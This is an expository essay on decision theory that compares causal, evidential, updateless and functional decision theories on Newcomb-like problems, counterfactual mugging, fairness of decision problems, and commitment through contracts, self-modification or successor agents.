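Suppose she is never wrong and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If it pays, she must have expected this, so the box must hold the cheque and the agent gains $3,000. If it takes the box for free, the box has a one in three chance of holding the bill and the agent's expected gain is about $2,667, so it pays. If the light is off, the agent expects to lose about $3,667 by paying and is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box for free, so it also pays. The agent foresees that it would pay either way, so it hands over a $2,000 fee to avoid looking at the light and then takes the box for free. It loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, ignores it, takes the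 box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

An EDT agent that could bind itself beforehand would avoid the loss. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind itself either and still does better, so this inability can't explain the difference. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* argues that Wells never specified a single decision problem in which CDT agents do better. According to this reply, the example could stand for four different problems, and EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. Even if Wells is right, the argument doesn't count against the updateless theories. The coin alone determines what is in the box, so the best policy is to take it for free whatever the light shows. A UDT agent therefore earns the same $1,000 as a CDT agent.

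Another of Wells's cases poses more of a problem for UDT. In Viewcomb, you may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. If the predictor is 90% reliable, an EDT agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking. The richest agents look for free and still take one box, as a UDT agent would. Wells calls the theory they follow insane and attributes their wealth to the predictor's favouritism.

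Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* explores whether there is a neutral way to compare winnings, in a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. With a 90% reliable predictor, Erica averages $900,000 over many rounds and Chloe $101,000. Chloe objects that Erica's rounds had more money in them, and suggests comparing how each strategy would have done on the same rounds. By that measure, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on either set. On Chloe's rounds, where the million is there 10% of the time, taking one box would have averaged $100,000 against her $101,000. On Erica's rounds, taking both would have averaged $901,000 against her $900,000.

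Erica then describes a game with a black door and a white door. A predictor with 80% accuracy puts $100 behind whichever door she expects you not to choose. If you always take black, you average $20, and taking white on the same rounds would have averaged $80. The same is true with the colours reversed, so by Chloe's standard both choices are irrational. Chloe revises her proposal, but the dialogue shows that each way of matching the rounds assumes a view about what an agent's choice can change. Erica lets the contents of the box vary with the choice and Chloe holds them fixed, which is the original disagreement between EDT and CDT.

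Intuition may not settle it either. Adam Elga's *Newcomb University* (2020) presents the dispute as a short play. Professor Causey keeps sticking a finger into special electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks people who touch it and gives a slightly worse shock to people who don't. If it predicts no touch, it shocks no one and plays a pleasant tune for anyone who touches it. Touching is better whatever the prediction, so Causey always touches the outlets and always gets a shock, while the students and cats who leave them alone are unharmed.

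Professor Evidentia wants to give a visitor a painful shock for the visitor's own good. Last week a machine predicted whether she would do this, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the visitor twenty shocks then. Shocking the visitor today would therefore be evidence that the visitor was spared the twenty. When the visitor tries to tell her what actually happened, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because knowing would take away her reason to give the shock.

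The visitor thinks both professors are mad, but they face the same choice apart from the staging, so anyone who condemns one should approve of the other. Elga suspects that the staging misleads our intuitions in at least one of the cases, and thinks each side should explain why the opposing intuition is tempting. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who report that they couldn't construct an "intuitively fair" dilemma in which FDT loses. If staging can change which choice seems mad, it can probably also change which problems seem fair.

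### Do unfair problems cancel out?

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* tries to avoid needing a neutral definition of fairness. It argues that for every unfair problem that favours CDT, you can construct another that favours FDT by the same amount. For example, a being who pays a million dollars to CDT agents has a counterpart who pays a million to FDT agents. Revenge has a counterpart called Newcomb's Apology, in which the opaque box is full if you would take one box in the original problem. If the two problems in each pair have equal weight, the unfair problems cancel out and only the fair ones affect the comparison.

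The post gives these scores, to which letters for the weights are added here:

| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | n |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | r |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | a |
| Prize for using CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 | c |
| Prize for using FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 | f |

Multiplying each score by its weight and subtracting CDT's total from FDT's gives FDT a lead of

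$999,000 × n + $1,000,000 × (a − r) + $1,000,000 × (f − c).

If a = r and f = c, the last two terms vanish and FDT leads by $999,000 × n. The arithmetic is right, so the argument depends on whether the weights are equal.

The post gives the problems in each pair equal weight because they are mirror images. It compares them to the possibility that other people secretly enjoy torture. We don't let that possibility change our ethics, partly because it is no more likely than that hidden beings hate torture even more than we think. Equal weights are reasonable if you know nothing that favours one problem over its counterpart. But you can't determine from symmetry alone which problems to pair. Schwarz sees Revenge as the counterpart of Newcomb's problem itself. If those two were the only problems and had equal weight, CDT would end up $1,000 × n ahead. To get the post's result, you have to put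 Newcomb's problem in a separate class before you start cancelling, because it is fair in the act sense. Someone who accepts only the causal sense would put it among the unfair problems and look for something to cancel it.

You may also know something about the world that breaks the symmetry. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people constantly decide whether to trust one another by judging character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That would make r small and help FDT. Schwarz wondered how much this depends on assuming that people care only about things like money, when they also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. But in a society that persecuted FDT agents, c would be larger than f, and Schwarz says an engineer would be wise not to build one there.

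The 2026 post's treatment of deception also depends on how much weight the agent gives to different problems. In the comments, its defender imagines a small version of Newcomb's problem, with stakes of $1 and $1,000, and a version of Revenge, with stakes of $1 million and $1 billion, that depends on what you would do in the small one. An FDT agent that gives the two equal weight takes both boxes in the small problem, because it might be the simulation on which the billion dollars depends. FDT's recommendation in the small problem therefore depends on which other problems the agent might be facing and how likely they are. Another commenter asked why an AI should assume that its probabilities for these problems are accurate, since people might well subject it to simulations it doesn't know about.

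Wei Dai, who set out the first version of UDT, has questioned whether it is useful to define a class of fair problems. He suggested looking for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems that we, or our AIs, can expect to face. On this approach, a problem's weight depends on how common it is, even if it rewards something arbitrary. Dai didn't think this meant giving up on problems like Agent Simulates Predictor. If one theory did well on them and another did well on everything else, an agent could first work out which kind of problem it was facing and then use the appropriate theory, and this procedure would itself be a decision theory that did well on both.

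Such an agent has to recognise the problem in time, and in Agent Simulates Predictor it does badly because it works out too much. Dai's approach also needs an estimate of how often each problem will come up, and this is hardest to estimate for the predictors and simulations in dispute. Another participant replied to Dai that fair classes are still worth studying, because one led to CDT and another to timeless decision theory, and that designing algorithms to cope with unfair treatment is a separate job.

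## Applying the fairness test to counterfactual mugging

Whether counterfactual mugging is fair depends on how much of the scenario counts as the problem. You can start the problem when Omega asks for the money, include only what happens on heads, or include everything from the coin toss onwards.

If the problem starts when Omega asks, it is fair in all three senses. Every agent can pay or refuse, and its payoff depends only on which it does. Agents that refuse end up $100 ahead of those that pay. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who couldn't think of an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses. They measure success by what an agent would get on average if it faced the dilemma repeatedly, and an FDT agent that kept facing the tails branch would lose $100 every time. To keep their claim, they have to count the coin toss as part of the dilemma.

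If the coin lands heads, Omega gives $10,000 to someone who would have paid on tails and nothing to someone who would have refused. Neither has done anything to cause the difference, so the heads branch fails the fairness test in the causal sense. It also fails in the act sense, because two people who behave identically in the situation they face receive different sums.

The whole game, by contrast, is fair in the act sense. The only act available is paying or refusing on tails, which causes the payoff on tails and, through the prediction, determines the payoff on heads. The game is still unfair in the causal sense, because nothing you do causes the payment on heads.

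| What counts as the problem | Causal sense | Act sense | Policy sense | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tails branch alone | Fair | Fair | Fair | Refusers, by $100 |
| The heads branch alone | Unfair | Unfair | Fair | Payers, by $10,000 |
| The whole game | Unfair | Fair | Fair | Payers, by $4,950 on average |

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say where a dilemma begins. They set aside problems that punish an agent for how it behaves "in a different decision problem", and the heads branch is one of these if you treat the request on tails as a separate problem. They defend Newcomb's problem by arguing that agents have a say in which act their decision procedure produces, even if they have no say in which procedure they use. This doesn't help much here, because on heads the agent's procedure never produces an act. A defender has to add that the agent has a say in what it would have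 done on tails, which means accepting something close to the policy sense.

Counterfactual mugging is clearly fair in the policy sense, which matches the definition in Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* (2017). One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed out that Omega's actions depend on your decision, not on the thoughts or algorithm behind it. Someone who would pay because of UDT gets the same $10,000 as someone who would pay out of generosity. The predicted agent also has the right information, because Omega predicts what you would do if you were told that the coin landed tails.

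This verdict assumes that Omega predicts what you would really do. Another commenter imagined a lesser Omega that guesses from what you have posted on LessWrong. If two people would both refuse to pay, but one has said online that they would, only that person collects on heads. That game is unfair even in the policy sense. The commenter advised arguing beforehand that you would pay, and then keeping your money if asked.

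A third commenter thought counterfactual mugging was conceptually the same as Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire rewards you for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you go on to drink it. The fairness test separates the two cases because the billionaire rewards a state of mind, while Omega rewards what you would do. Two people who both end up not drinking the toxin can receive different sums, because one of them sincerely intended to drink it and then backed out.

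If you think a good theory needs to do well only on problems that are fair in the causal sense, you can refuse to pay Omega without that counting against your theory. You can say about the $10,000 what defenders of CDT say about Newcomb's million, that it was never available to you. If you accept the policy sense, the problem is fair, and a theory whose followers average $0 when others average $4,950 has done badly on it. If you prefer the act sense, you first have to decide whether the toss is part of the problem. That is very close to deciding whether to judge the choice by the branch or by the whole game, so the act sense won't settle the dispute over paying.

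### Fair problems that favour refusing

Accepting a problem as fair means accepting that its results count, but it doesn't determine which policy gets the best results. One of Nesov's commenters reversed the amounts, so that Omega asks for $10,000 on tails and would have given you $100 on heads. This version is as fair as the original, but the policy of paying has an expected value of −$4,950.

The No-mega case keeps the original amounts and adds No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. In the first version, from Caspian's *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, No-mega turns up and you have nothing to decide. Caspian then imagines a magic box with a number p written on it. When you open the box, No-mega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays the usual game. You can commit yourself before opening it. By the earlier calculation,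 paying is the better policy only when p is below 99/299, or about 0.331. A commenter in the thread got 9/29, about 0.310, by using stakes of 10 and 1 instead of 10,000 and 100. For a payment c and a prize R, the threshold is (R − c)/(3R − c). It stays below one third however small the payment is, because Omega gives the prize only on heads, while No-mega doesn't toss a coin.

Omega therefore has to be about twice as likely as No-mega before paying is worthwhile. One commenter doubted that the case counts against UDT in particular, since the two beings are about equally likely to exist. But equal odds would favour refusing, which would be worth $5,000 against $2,475 for paying. The same commenter also mentioned MetaOmega, who pays the $10,000 to exactly those people whom No-mega would leave with nothing. If MetaOmega is as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out and the choice depends only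 on Omega's game. Like the earlier attempt to cancel out unfair problems, this argument depends on the weights given to each case.

This commenter felt that No-mega was cheating but couldn't explain why. One explanation is that No-mega, taken alone, rewards you for what you would do in a problem you aren't facing, which makes it unfair in the act sense. But the same is true of the heads branch of Omega's game. If you count that game as fair because every payoff depends on its only act, you have to count Caspian's box as fair for the same reason.

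Some of the rival beings in the thread are unfair. In one commenter's "counter-counterfactual mugging", Omega scans your brain and empties your bank account if you have precommitted to paying, but gives you $1 million if you haven't precommitted to anything. Two people who would both pay end up with very different sums if one has precommitted and the other would decide on the spot. This setup is unfair even in the policy sense, so it is no reason to doubt a theory that recommends paying.

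Yudkowsky's reply to Caspian depended on what the predicted agent knows. Someone who has never heard of No-mega has no reason to refuse Omega because of it. If No-mega predicts what Yudkowsky would do without knowing about No-mega, it predicts that he would pay, and he gets nothing. He gets the $10,000 only if No-mega predicts what he would do knowing about it. This is a good reply to the first version of the case, but it doesn't work for the box, because you can read p before you open the box, and the predicted agent can know p too.

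Another commenter replied that the problem stipulates that Omega exists. Omega and No-mega may be equally improbable beforehand, but once you meet Omega, its probability is close to 1, while No-mega's is still close to 0.

This reply is suspicious for an updateless agent. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a later LessWrong post, asks why an agent that updates on meeting Omega shouldn't also update on how the coin landed. An agent that updates on neither has to follow whichever policy was best before it met Omega, when No-mega was still possible. It must still include No-mega in its expected-utility calculation after meeting Omega, because the two needn't exist in the same world. No-mega rewards the agent for what it would do if Omega asked, even in a world where Omega never appears.

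One commenter on the post replied that people normally specify the agent's prior as part of the thought experiment. Outside a thought experiment, the commenter said, an agent would have a much broader prior and would pay because beings like Omega are more likely than beings like No-mega. Another commenter added that a thought experiment examines one feature of a theory, so if the background odds of anti-muggers affect the answer, we should change the experiment to exclude anti-muggers.

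This preserves the expected gain of $4,950 in Nesov's case only if "you face Omega" is part of the agent's prior, rather than something it learns when Omega appears. For an agent outside the story, the answer depends on the prior probabilities it assigns to the two kinds of being. One of Nesov's commenters expected to meet neither, couldn't rule out fallible human versions of either, and declined to precommit to paying or refusing.

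### Does the problem need a strange being?

Omega can predict what people will do and gives away large sums for no obvious reason, so you might suspect that nothing like this game could happen without Omega. One commenter compared studying the case to "being vaccinated against a fictitious disease". Another asked why a being that can predict people would ever toss a coin that might cost it money.

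The second question does raise a real condition. As a participant in the thread pointed out, Omega must decide to play without relying on advance knowledge of the coin. If Omega could foresee the toss and played only when the coin would land tails, nobody would ever collect and paying would be a pure loss.

The predictor doesn't have to be superhuman. At Nesov's stakes, an accuracy just above 50.5% makes paying the better policy. A friend who asked for $10 on tails and offered $20 on heads would have to be right more than 75% of the time, which is difficult but possible. One commenter planned to try the game on friends and expected 59% of them to pay, but never did. The results would have been hard to interpret, since people may pay a friend to seem generous or to join in the joke.

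Garrabrant's card game does without the mysterious benefactor. Alice has drawn a low card. She can show it to Bob and lose nothing, or hide it and lose 25 cents if he knows that she always hides her card. Bob has an ordinary motive, which is to guess well. If he states probability *p* that the card is high, he loses *p*² dollars when it is low and (1 − *p*)² when it is high. If he really believes the probability is *q*, his expected loss is

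(1 − *q*) × *p*² + *q* × (1 − *p*)²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so he does best by stating what he believes.

Suppose Alice always hides a high card and shows a low one with probability *s*. When Bob sees no card, he should assign probability 1/(2 − *s*) to a high card. Alice's average loss is 1/(2(2 − *s*)) dollars. It rises from 25 cents if she never shows a low card to 50 cents if she always does, because showing low cards more often makes a hidden card stronger evidence of a high one.

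| | Counterfactual mugging | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Tails | A low card |
| What the best policy costs it there | $100 | 25 cents |
| What that policy gains in the other case | $10,000 | 75 cents |
| Average advantage of the policy | $4,950 | 25 cents |

Demski and Garrabrant call the two problems equivalent, and the fairness verdict is the same for both. If Alice draws a high card, she hides it under either policy, but she loses 25 cents if she would also have hidden a low card and a dollar if she would have revealed it. The game is therefore fair in the policy sense but not in the causal sense.

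Paying Omega on tails costs $100 whatever Omega thinks of you, but what Alice loses by hiding a low card depends on what Bob thinks of her. If he expects her to show low cards, he will take a hidden card to be high, and hiding a low one will cost her a dollar. Demski and Garrabrant avoid this by stipulating that Bob reasons well about Alice.

They also stipulate that Alice plays only once. If she played every week, Bob could learn her habits, and even a CDT agent might hide a low card today to protect a high one next week. Most real secrecy involves this kind of repetition. For example, a press officer may refuse to comment on false rumours as well as true ones because she knows that journalists will call again.

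In the lottery-ticket story, your friend Bob buys you one of the last two tickets and picks the loser. The ticket cost $100 and had an even chance of winning $10,000, so buying it was worth $4,900 to you on average. The odds are right, but the story leaves out an important condition, that Bob would have kept the winnings if he thought you wouldn't cover a loss. If he would have handed them over anyway, you would do $50 better on average by reimbursing him only when the ticket wins.

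To match Nesov's case, Bob would have to buy the ticket whether or not he expects you to pay, then give you a winning ticket only if he judges that you would have paid for a losing one. If he bought the ticket only when he expected repayment, the case would be closer to Parfit's hitchhiker, because someone he correctly expected to refuse would never be asked to pay.

Even with the link added, your friendship with Bob gives you reasons to repay him that don't apply to Omega. He also lost $100 trying to help you, and you might repay him for that reason alone, without thinking about what would have happened if he had picked the other ticket. People's readiness to pay Bob is therefore weak evidence that they should pay Omega.

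Another commenter gives an example closer to everyday life. We like to have friends who would give us $1,000 in a once-in-a-lifetime emergency, even though they would be unlikely to get it back, because they believe we would do the same for them. We don't call such friends irrational. The link is present in this example because each friend's help depends on a judgement about what the other would do if their positions were reversed.

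The reply was that you and your friend might swap positions later, so the case isn't purely counterfactual. We can remove that possibility by supposing you are certain that you will never need help again and that nobody else will find out what you do. You might still give your friend the $1,000, but they badly need it, whereas paying Omega helps nobody you care about.

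## Building an agent that pays: commitment, self-modification and successors

Nesov's agent hears about the game too late to prepare for it. An agent that expected such offers could arrange in advance to pay, even if it should refuse, by its own decision theory, once the coin had landed tails. It could sign a contract, resolve to pay, rewrite its decision procedure, or build a successor to act in its place. Both sides agree that such steps can be worth taking, but they disagree about whether a capable agent must be able to take them and whether building an agent that pays shows that paying is rational.

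### Four ways to secure the payment

The simplest arrangement, which Nesov mentions in *Counterfactual Mugging*, is a contract with a third party that costs you $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and you refuse. On tails you then choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so even a CDT agent pays. Any penalty above $100 is enough if enforcement is certain. A larger one costs nothing extra, because you never incur it, and it helps when enforcement is doubtful. If the third party collects with probability *e*, a penalty of *F* dollars works when *e* × *F* is more than 100, so a $1,000 penalty needs a better than 10% chance of enforcement.

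The weakness of this contract is that the third party may release you from it. If the coin lands tails and you pay Omega, the third party gets nothing, so you could offer them $50 to cancel the contract, which would leave each of you $50 better off. An accurate Omega would foresee this and give you nothing on heads, so you need a third party who can't or won't release you.

An inner resolution needs only willpower, but a CDT agent that resolved yesterday to pay still compares −$100 with $0 today, because breaking the resolution carries no penalty. The resolution holds if the agent would feel worse about breaking it than about losing $100, or if the agent can stop itself from reconsidering. Even an unreliable resolution has an expected value of $4,950 × *k* if the agent keeps it with probability *k* and Omega predicts payment with the same probability.

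Relying on a weak resolution can do harm in other cases. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best plan is to go and stay sober, but if she can't do that, she should stay at home. Meacham admits that his own rule, which ranks strategies as if the agent will follow them, implies that she should go.

Rewriting yourself means replacing your decision rule so that you no longer make the comparison that favours refusing. This requires access to your own decision procedure and a good understanding of it. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents whose plans and later choices conflict have an incentive to modify themselves in this way, but doing so is "inherently risky". Building a successor requires the same understanding and the ability to construct another agent. The maker also has to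 hand over both the money and the decision, because otherwise Omega will ask the maker instead.

| Method | Ability it needs | When it must happen | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contract | Finding someone to enforce a penalty | Before the prediction, once you can describe the game | The other party releases you or can't collect |
| Inner resolution | Willpower | Before the prediction, though it can be general | You reconsider on tails |
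| Rewriting yourself | Access to your own decision procedure | Before the prediction, though it can be general | You make a mistake, or later change yourself back |
| Building a successor | Constructing an agent and giving it control | Before Omega predicts from the successor or its design | The successor departs from the design, or you keep control |

The times in the table are the deadlines for a CDT agent, which takes these steps only to influence Omega's prediction. In Nesov's case the agent gets no warning. As a commenter under *Precommitting to paying Omega* pointed out, any "brain-hacking" has to happen before the situation arises, unless you are already someone who would pay.

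You could therefore prepare only by making a general commitment. Nesov told one commenter that you can precommit to paying in exactly the situation he described, not to giving $100 to anyone who asks, or you can generalise and decide each case on the spot in a way your earlier self would endorse. A contract covering games nobody has thought of would be hard to draft, but a rewritten decision rule could cover them. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, an agent that starts with theory X and makes such a general commitment becomes "Son of X". The scope of the commitment depends on what X endorsed when the agent made it.

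### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at time 1, before it learns how the coin landed. Omega scans the agent's code to predict what it will do. The agent considers whether its new self should pay on tails.

If Omega scans after time 1, the rewrite affects the prediction. A successor that pays then has the usual ex ante value of $4,950, while one that refuses is worth $0, so the agent builds one that pays.

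If Omega made its scan before time 1, a CDT agent treats the prediction as fixed. Let *r* be its probability that Omega predicted payment. The two possible successors are then worth:

Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × *r* × $10,000 = −50 + 5,000*r*

Refuse: 0.5 × *r* × $10,000 = 5,000*r*

The paying successor is worth $50 less than the refusing one, whatever *r* is. The agent therefore designs a successor that pays if the scan came after time 1 and refuses if it came before.

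This successor is called *Son-of-CDT*. According to *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem if Omega examined the successor itself. It takes both if Omega examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would produce. Any further agents it builds follow the same rule, so they also take both boxes when Omega based its prediction on the original agent.

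An accurate Omega with an old scan can work out that the agent will include this exception, so it gives the agent nothing on heads. A UDT agent, which was updateless from the start, treats even a very old prediction as depending on its policy, so it pays.

| When Omega scanned | CDT's values at time 1 for paying and refusing | Son-of-CDT | Agent using UDT from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| After time 1 | $4,950 and $0 | Pays, and averages $4,950 | Pays, and averages $4,950 |
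| Before time 1 | $50 less for paying | Refuses, and averages $0 | Pays, and averages $4,950 |

In one LessWrong discussion of precommitment, a participant asked whether it would matter if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago but only came for the money now. The date makes no difference to the CDT agent at time 1, provided the agent doesn't know the result and Omega hasn't yet made its prediction.

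Whether son-of-CDT pays also depends on whether the rewrite can causally affect what Omega finds, and timing is only a rough guide to that. If the agent rewrites itself today and Omega tomorrow scans a backup made yesterday, the rewrite doesn't affect what Omega finds. Son-of-CDT therefore refuses to pay, even though the scan comes after the rewrite.

The exception is useful only if the successor can tell the two kinds of scan apart. Suppose it can't, and a fraction *m* of the muggings it will face rely on old scans. A rule of always paying then beats a rule of always refusing by

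(1 − *m*) × $4,950 − *m* × $50 = $4,950 − $5,000 × *m*.

Even under CDT, the agent should build an unconditional payer unless more than 99% of muggings rely on old scans. So a CDT agent that couldn't write a reliable exception for those cases might build a successor much like UDT, at least for this game.

An EDT agent that doesn't yet know the result would have no reason to make the exception. Building a payer is good evidence that an accurate predictor with an old scan foresaw a payer, so paying is worth $4,950 in both rows. But the agent has to build the payer before it learns that the coin landed tails, because afterwards refusing is the better choice even under EDT.

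### The cost of ignoring old predictions

Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma to show how a CDT agent can lose its reason to modify itself if it waits too long. At time 1 the agent can modify itself, and at time 2 somebody copies it. Each copy can modify itself at time 3, and the copies play each other at time 4. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. At time 1, a CDT agent makes itself a cooperator, because whatever it becomes will be copied. If it reaches time 3 unchanged, it doesn't modify itself and defects, because it treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own.

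The agent wants the same things at both times, but under CDT the set of events it thinks it can influence changes. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of preferences and counterfactuals an *optimisation target*, and describe CDT's target as drifting over time. At time *t*, a CDT agent wants to stop further drift, so it fixes the target as it stands at *t*. It can then still affect predictions made after *t*, but it remains indifferent to those made before.

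Their *Retro Blackmail* case shows how much that indifference can cost. A researcher has stolen an AI system's original source code and can release a virus that will cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and can still install a patch that would make it refuse. If the AI reasoned that the researcher could foresee the patch from the original code, it would install the patch, and the researcher would not release the virus.

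A CDT agent instead treats the prediction made from its old code as beyond its control. If it is sure that the researcher's simulated copy will decline the patch, it expects the virus to arrive whatever it does. Installing the patch would then raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would pay $49 million to avoid installing it.

Choosing whole policies isn't enough to solve this problem. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an updateless version of CDT refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it doesn't treat the researcher's prediction as depending on its policy. UDT also needs its other component, the assumption that identical computations give identical outputs. It needs both components in muggings based on old scans too.

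### Must a capable agent be able to bind itself?

In his exchange with Leong, Demski argued that we should expect highly capable agents to pay, because they would modify themselves if necessary to behave as they would have precommitted to. He thought this made a theory that recommends paying worth studying and imitating, whether or not people call it the right decision theory.

Part of this claim is true by definition, because Demski counts the ability to modify oneself as part of being highly capable. The agent must also expect games of this kind, act before the relevant predictions, and think the change worth its cost. If it gives probability *π* to facing counterfactual mugging with a later scan, becoming a payer is worth *π* × $4,950. A rewrite that costs $1 is worthwhile only if *π* is above about 1 in 5,000. A general rewrite may help with many other problems, so Demski's prediction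 is more convincing for an agent that often deals with good predictors than for one that might meet Omega once.

Even then, the prediction doesn't cover every mugging. A very capable CDT agent would build Son-of-CDT, which refuses to pay if the scan was made before it was built. Demski accepted something close to this, noting that a CDT agent settles which muggings its successor will pay when it makes itself updateless. He also warned that many details of his argument fail for agents with limited reasoning ability.

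In a 2010 post, Benja Fallenstein justified UDT by appeal to self-modification. On this account, the best choice given what you knew yesterday differs from the best choice given what you know today. Because acting inconsistently over time is bad, you should make yourself an agent that follows the earlier judgement. Paying on tails is then the least bad way to handle the conflict, though it still isn't the best act given everything you know. This account fits the causal timeline well, but it gives no reason to pay when no earlier self had an incentive to become a payer.

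Many defenders of UDT and FDT think no separate act of commitment is needed. In a LessWrong discussion about blackmail, one participant argued that your source code already determines what you would do, so it makes no sense to think of precommitment as a change at a particular moment. You can only discover your strategy or let others know about it. Another replied that somebody can consider a strategy at ten o'clock and adopt it half an hour later, and may back out if the situation arises in between. Both can be right, because your source code may determine what you will do at eleven by determining what you decide at half past ten.

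Meacham's rule also works without a past commitment. It prescribes the acts the agent would have bound itself to, had it been able to, and requires no willpower, plans or foresight. Gauthier and McClennen defend an approach often called *resolute choice*, on which it can be rational to carry out a plan even when abandoning it has come to look better. Meacham says their approach, unlike his, requires an earlier commitment. If you had planned to pay Omega, resolute choice could explain why you should pay. In Nesov's case you never made a plan, so you would need a further reason to act as though you had.

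### Is it the theory's fault if an agent can't bind itself?

Someone who thinks you should refuse can agree that the ability to bind yourself is valuable but deny that every rational agent has it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne take this view, writing that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham uses the name *Binding Principle* for their claim that a disaster doesn't count against a theory if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer it.

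Their case of Satan's Apple illustrates the kind of loss the principle excuses. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, ever faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking any single piece doesn't affect whether the total is infinite, so standard decision theory recommends taking each one. Eve takes them all and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by taking none. If she could bind herself, she would agree to take only a finite number.

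Meacham gives two main reasons for rejecting the principle. Letting Eve bind herself gives her extra options, so it creates a different decision problem. Her doing well in that problem doesn't justify a theory that leads her to disaster in the original one. He compares this to defending CDT by supposing that the agent can randomise. In one well-known case, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and will be waiting for him there. The man would have a 50% chance of surviving if he could choose by a coin toss that Death couldn't predict, but this doesn't tell us what he should do without such a coin.

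His other reason is that some theories avoid such bad results without binding. Meacham's own rule would have Eve stop after a finite number of pieces, even though she can't bind herself. The principle might seem attractive to someone who assumed that no theory could do this, because it would then be unfair to blame one theory for the result.

These are good reasons to reject the Binding Principle, but they matter less for counterfactual mugging than for Satan's Apple. Eve ends up worse off for certain, and she agrees throughout that this is a disaster, whereas someone who refuses Omega on tails ends up $100 better off. To count the refuser's poor prospects as a bad result, you must already give weight to the heads branch. Rejecting the principle allows that result to count against CDT, but doesn't show how much.

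Inability to commit doesn't explain all of CDT's losses. Meacham points out that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem acts before a CDT agent is born, the agent takes both boxes and ends up poor even if it can bind itself. Son-of-CDT likewise gets nothing from an Omega whose scan was taken before it was built. Its maker had full power to create an agent that pays, but doing so would have been irrational under CDT.

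A defender of CDT can reply more generally that a theory isn't refuted just because it advises you to become an agent who doesn't follow it. Derek Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*. If a robber will leave only when threats no longer work on you, it may be rational to take a drug that makes you act irrationally for an hour. Having a good reason to take the drug doesn't make what you do under its influence rational.

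This reply blocks any direct step from "you should become a payer" to "you should pay". But the robber case differs from counterfactual mugging in that the drug works by damaging your judgement, whereas a UDT agent can pay Omega with its judgement intact and explain which policy it is following. If an agent can become a payer just by thinking it through, it is less obvious that it has made itself irrational. Defenders of paying ask why an agent should need an expensive device to keep its plans when it could learn to keep them without one.

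Schmied (2026) tries to end the dispute by treating FDT as a theory of commitment. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how to make our future selves choose irrationally when that is useful. Schmied thinks this is easier to accept than Meacham's proposal, which gives the same advice but counts the resulting acts as rational.

Timing is a problem for the claim that commitment theory and FDT make the same recommendations. If a CDT agent chooses its commitment by looking at what the commitment will cause, it will exclude predictions made before it committed, whereas FDT includes them. Schmied answers that this makes almost no difference to humans, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough to tell the two kinds of commitment apart. That is plausible for people, but less reassuring for a program whose original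 code somebody has kept, as in Retro Blackmail.

### Does building a payer show that paying is rational?

The successor answer shows that a CDT agent with enough notice should produce an agent that pays, but it doesn't by itself show that the original agent should pay if it is still unchanged when the coin lands tails. Similarly, almost everyone would agree that you should sign the $1,000 contract and pay once it binds you, but nobody would infer that you should pay if you had never signed.

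One LessWrong user informally asked a similar question of a few people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They had to write a program to make the choice, and Omega would read its code before filling the boxes. They said they would write one that takes one box. This is consistent with taking both boxes themselves, because the program's code causes Omega to fill the box, whereas their own choice in the original problem would come too late. Someone can likewise approve of a program that pays Omega and still refuse to pay on tails themselves.

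If we ask whether the successor itself is right to pay, we return to the dispute over whether to judge acts or dispositions. The maker's approval can't settle that dispute, because the maker was choosing what to build and didn't yet know the result of the coin toss.

An agent built after the mugging was set up raises another difficulty. If Omega predicted the agent's choice from a finished design, the maker could have affected the prediction by choosing a different design. If Omega predicted what the maker would later design, a CDT maker would treat that prediction as fixed and build an agent that refuses. So the maker cares whether the prediction came before or after its own choice, not whether the successor already existed.

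Leong suggested that an agent in this position might still have time to commit to paying after it comes into existence but before it hears about the game. A UDT agent could do this but wouldn't need to. A CDT agent would decline, because it would see an expected loss of $50 and no effect on the prediction.

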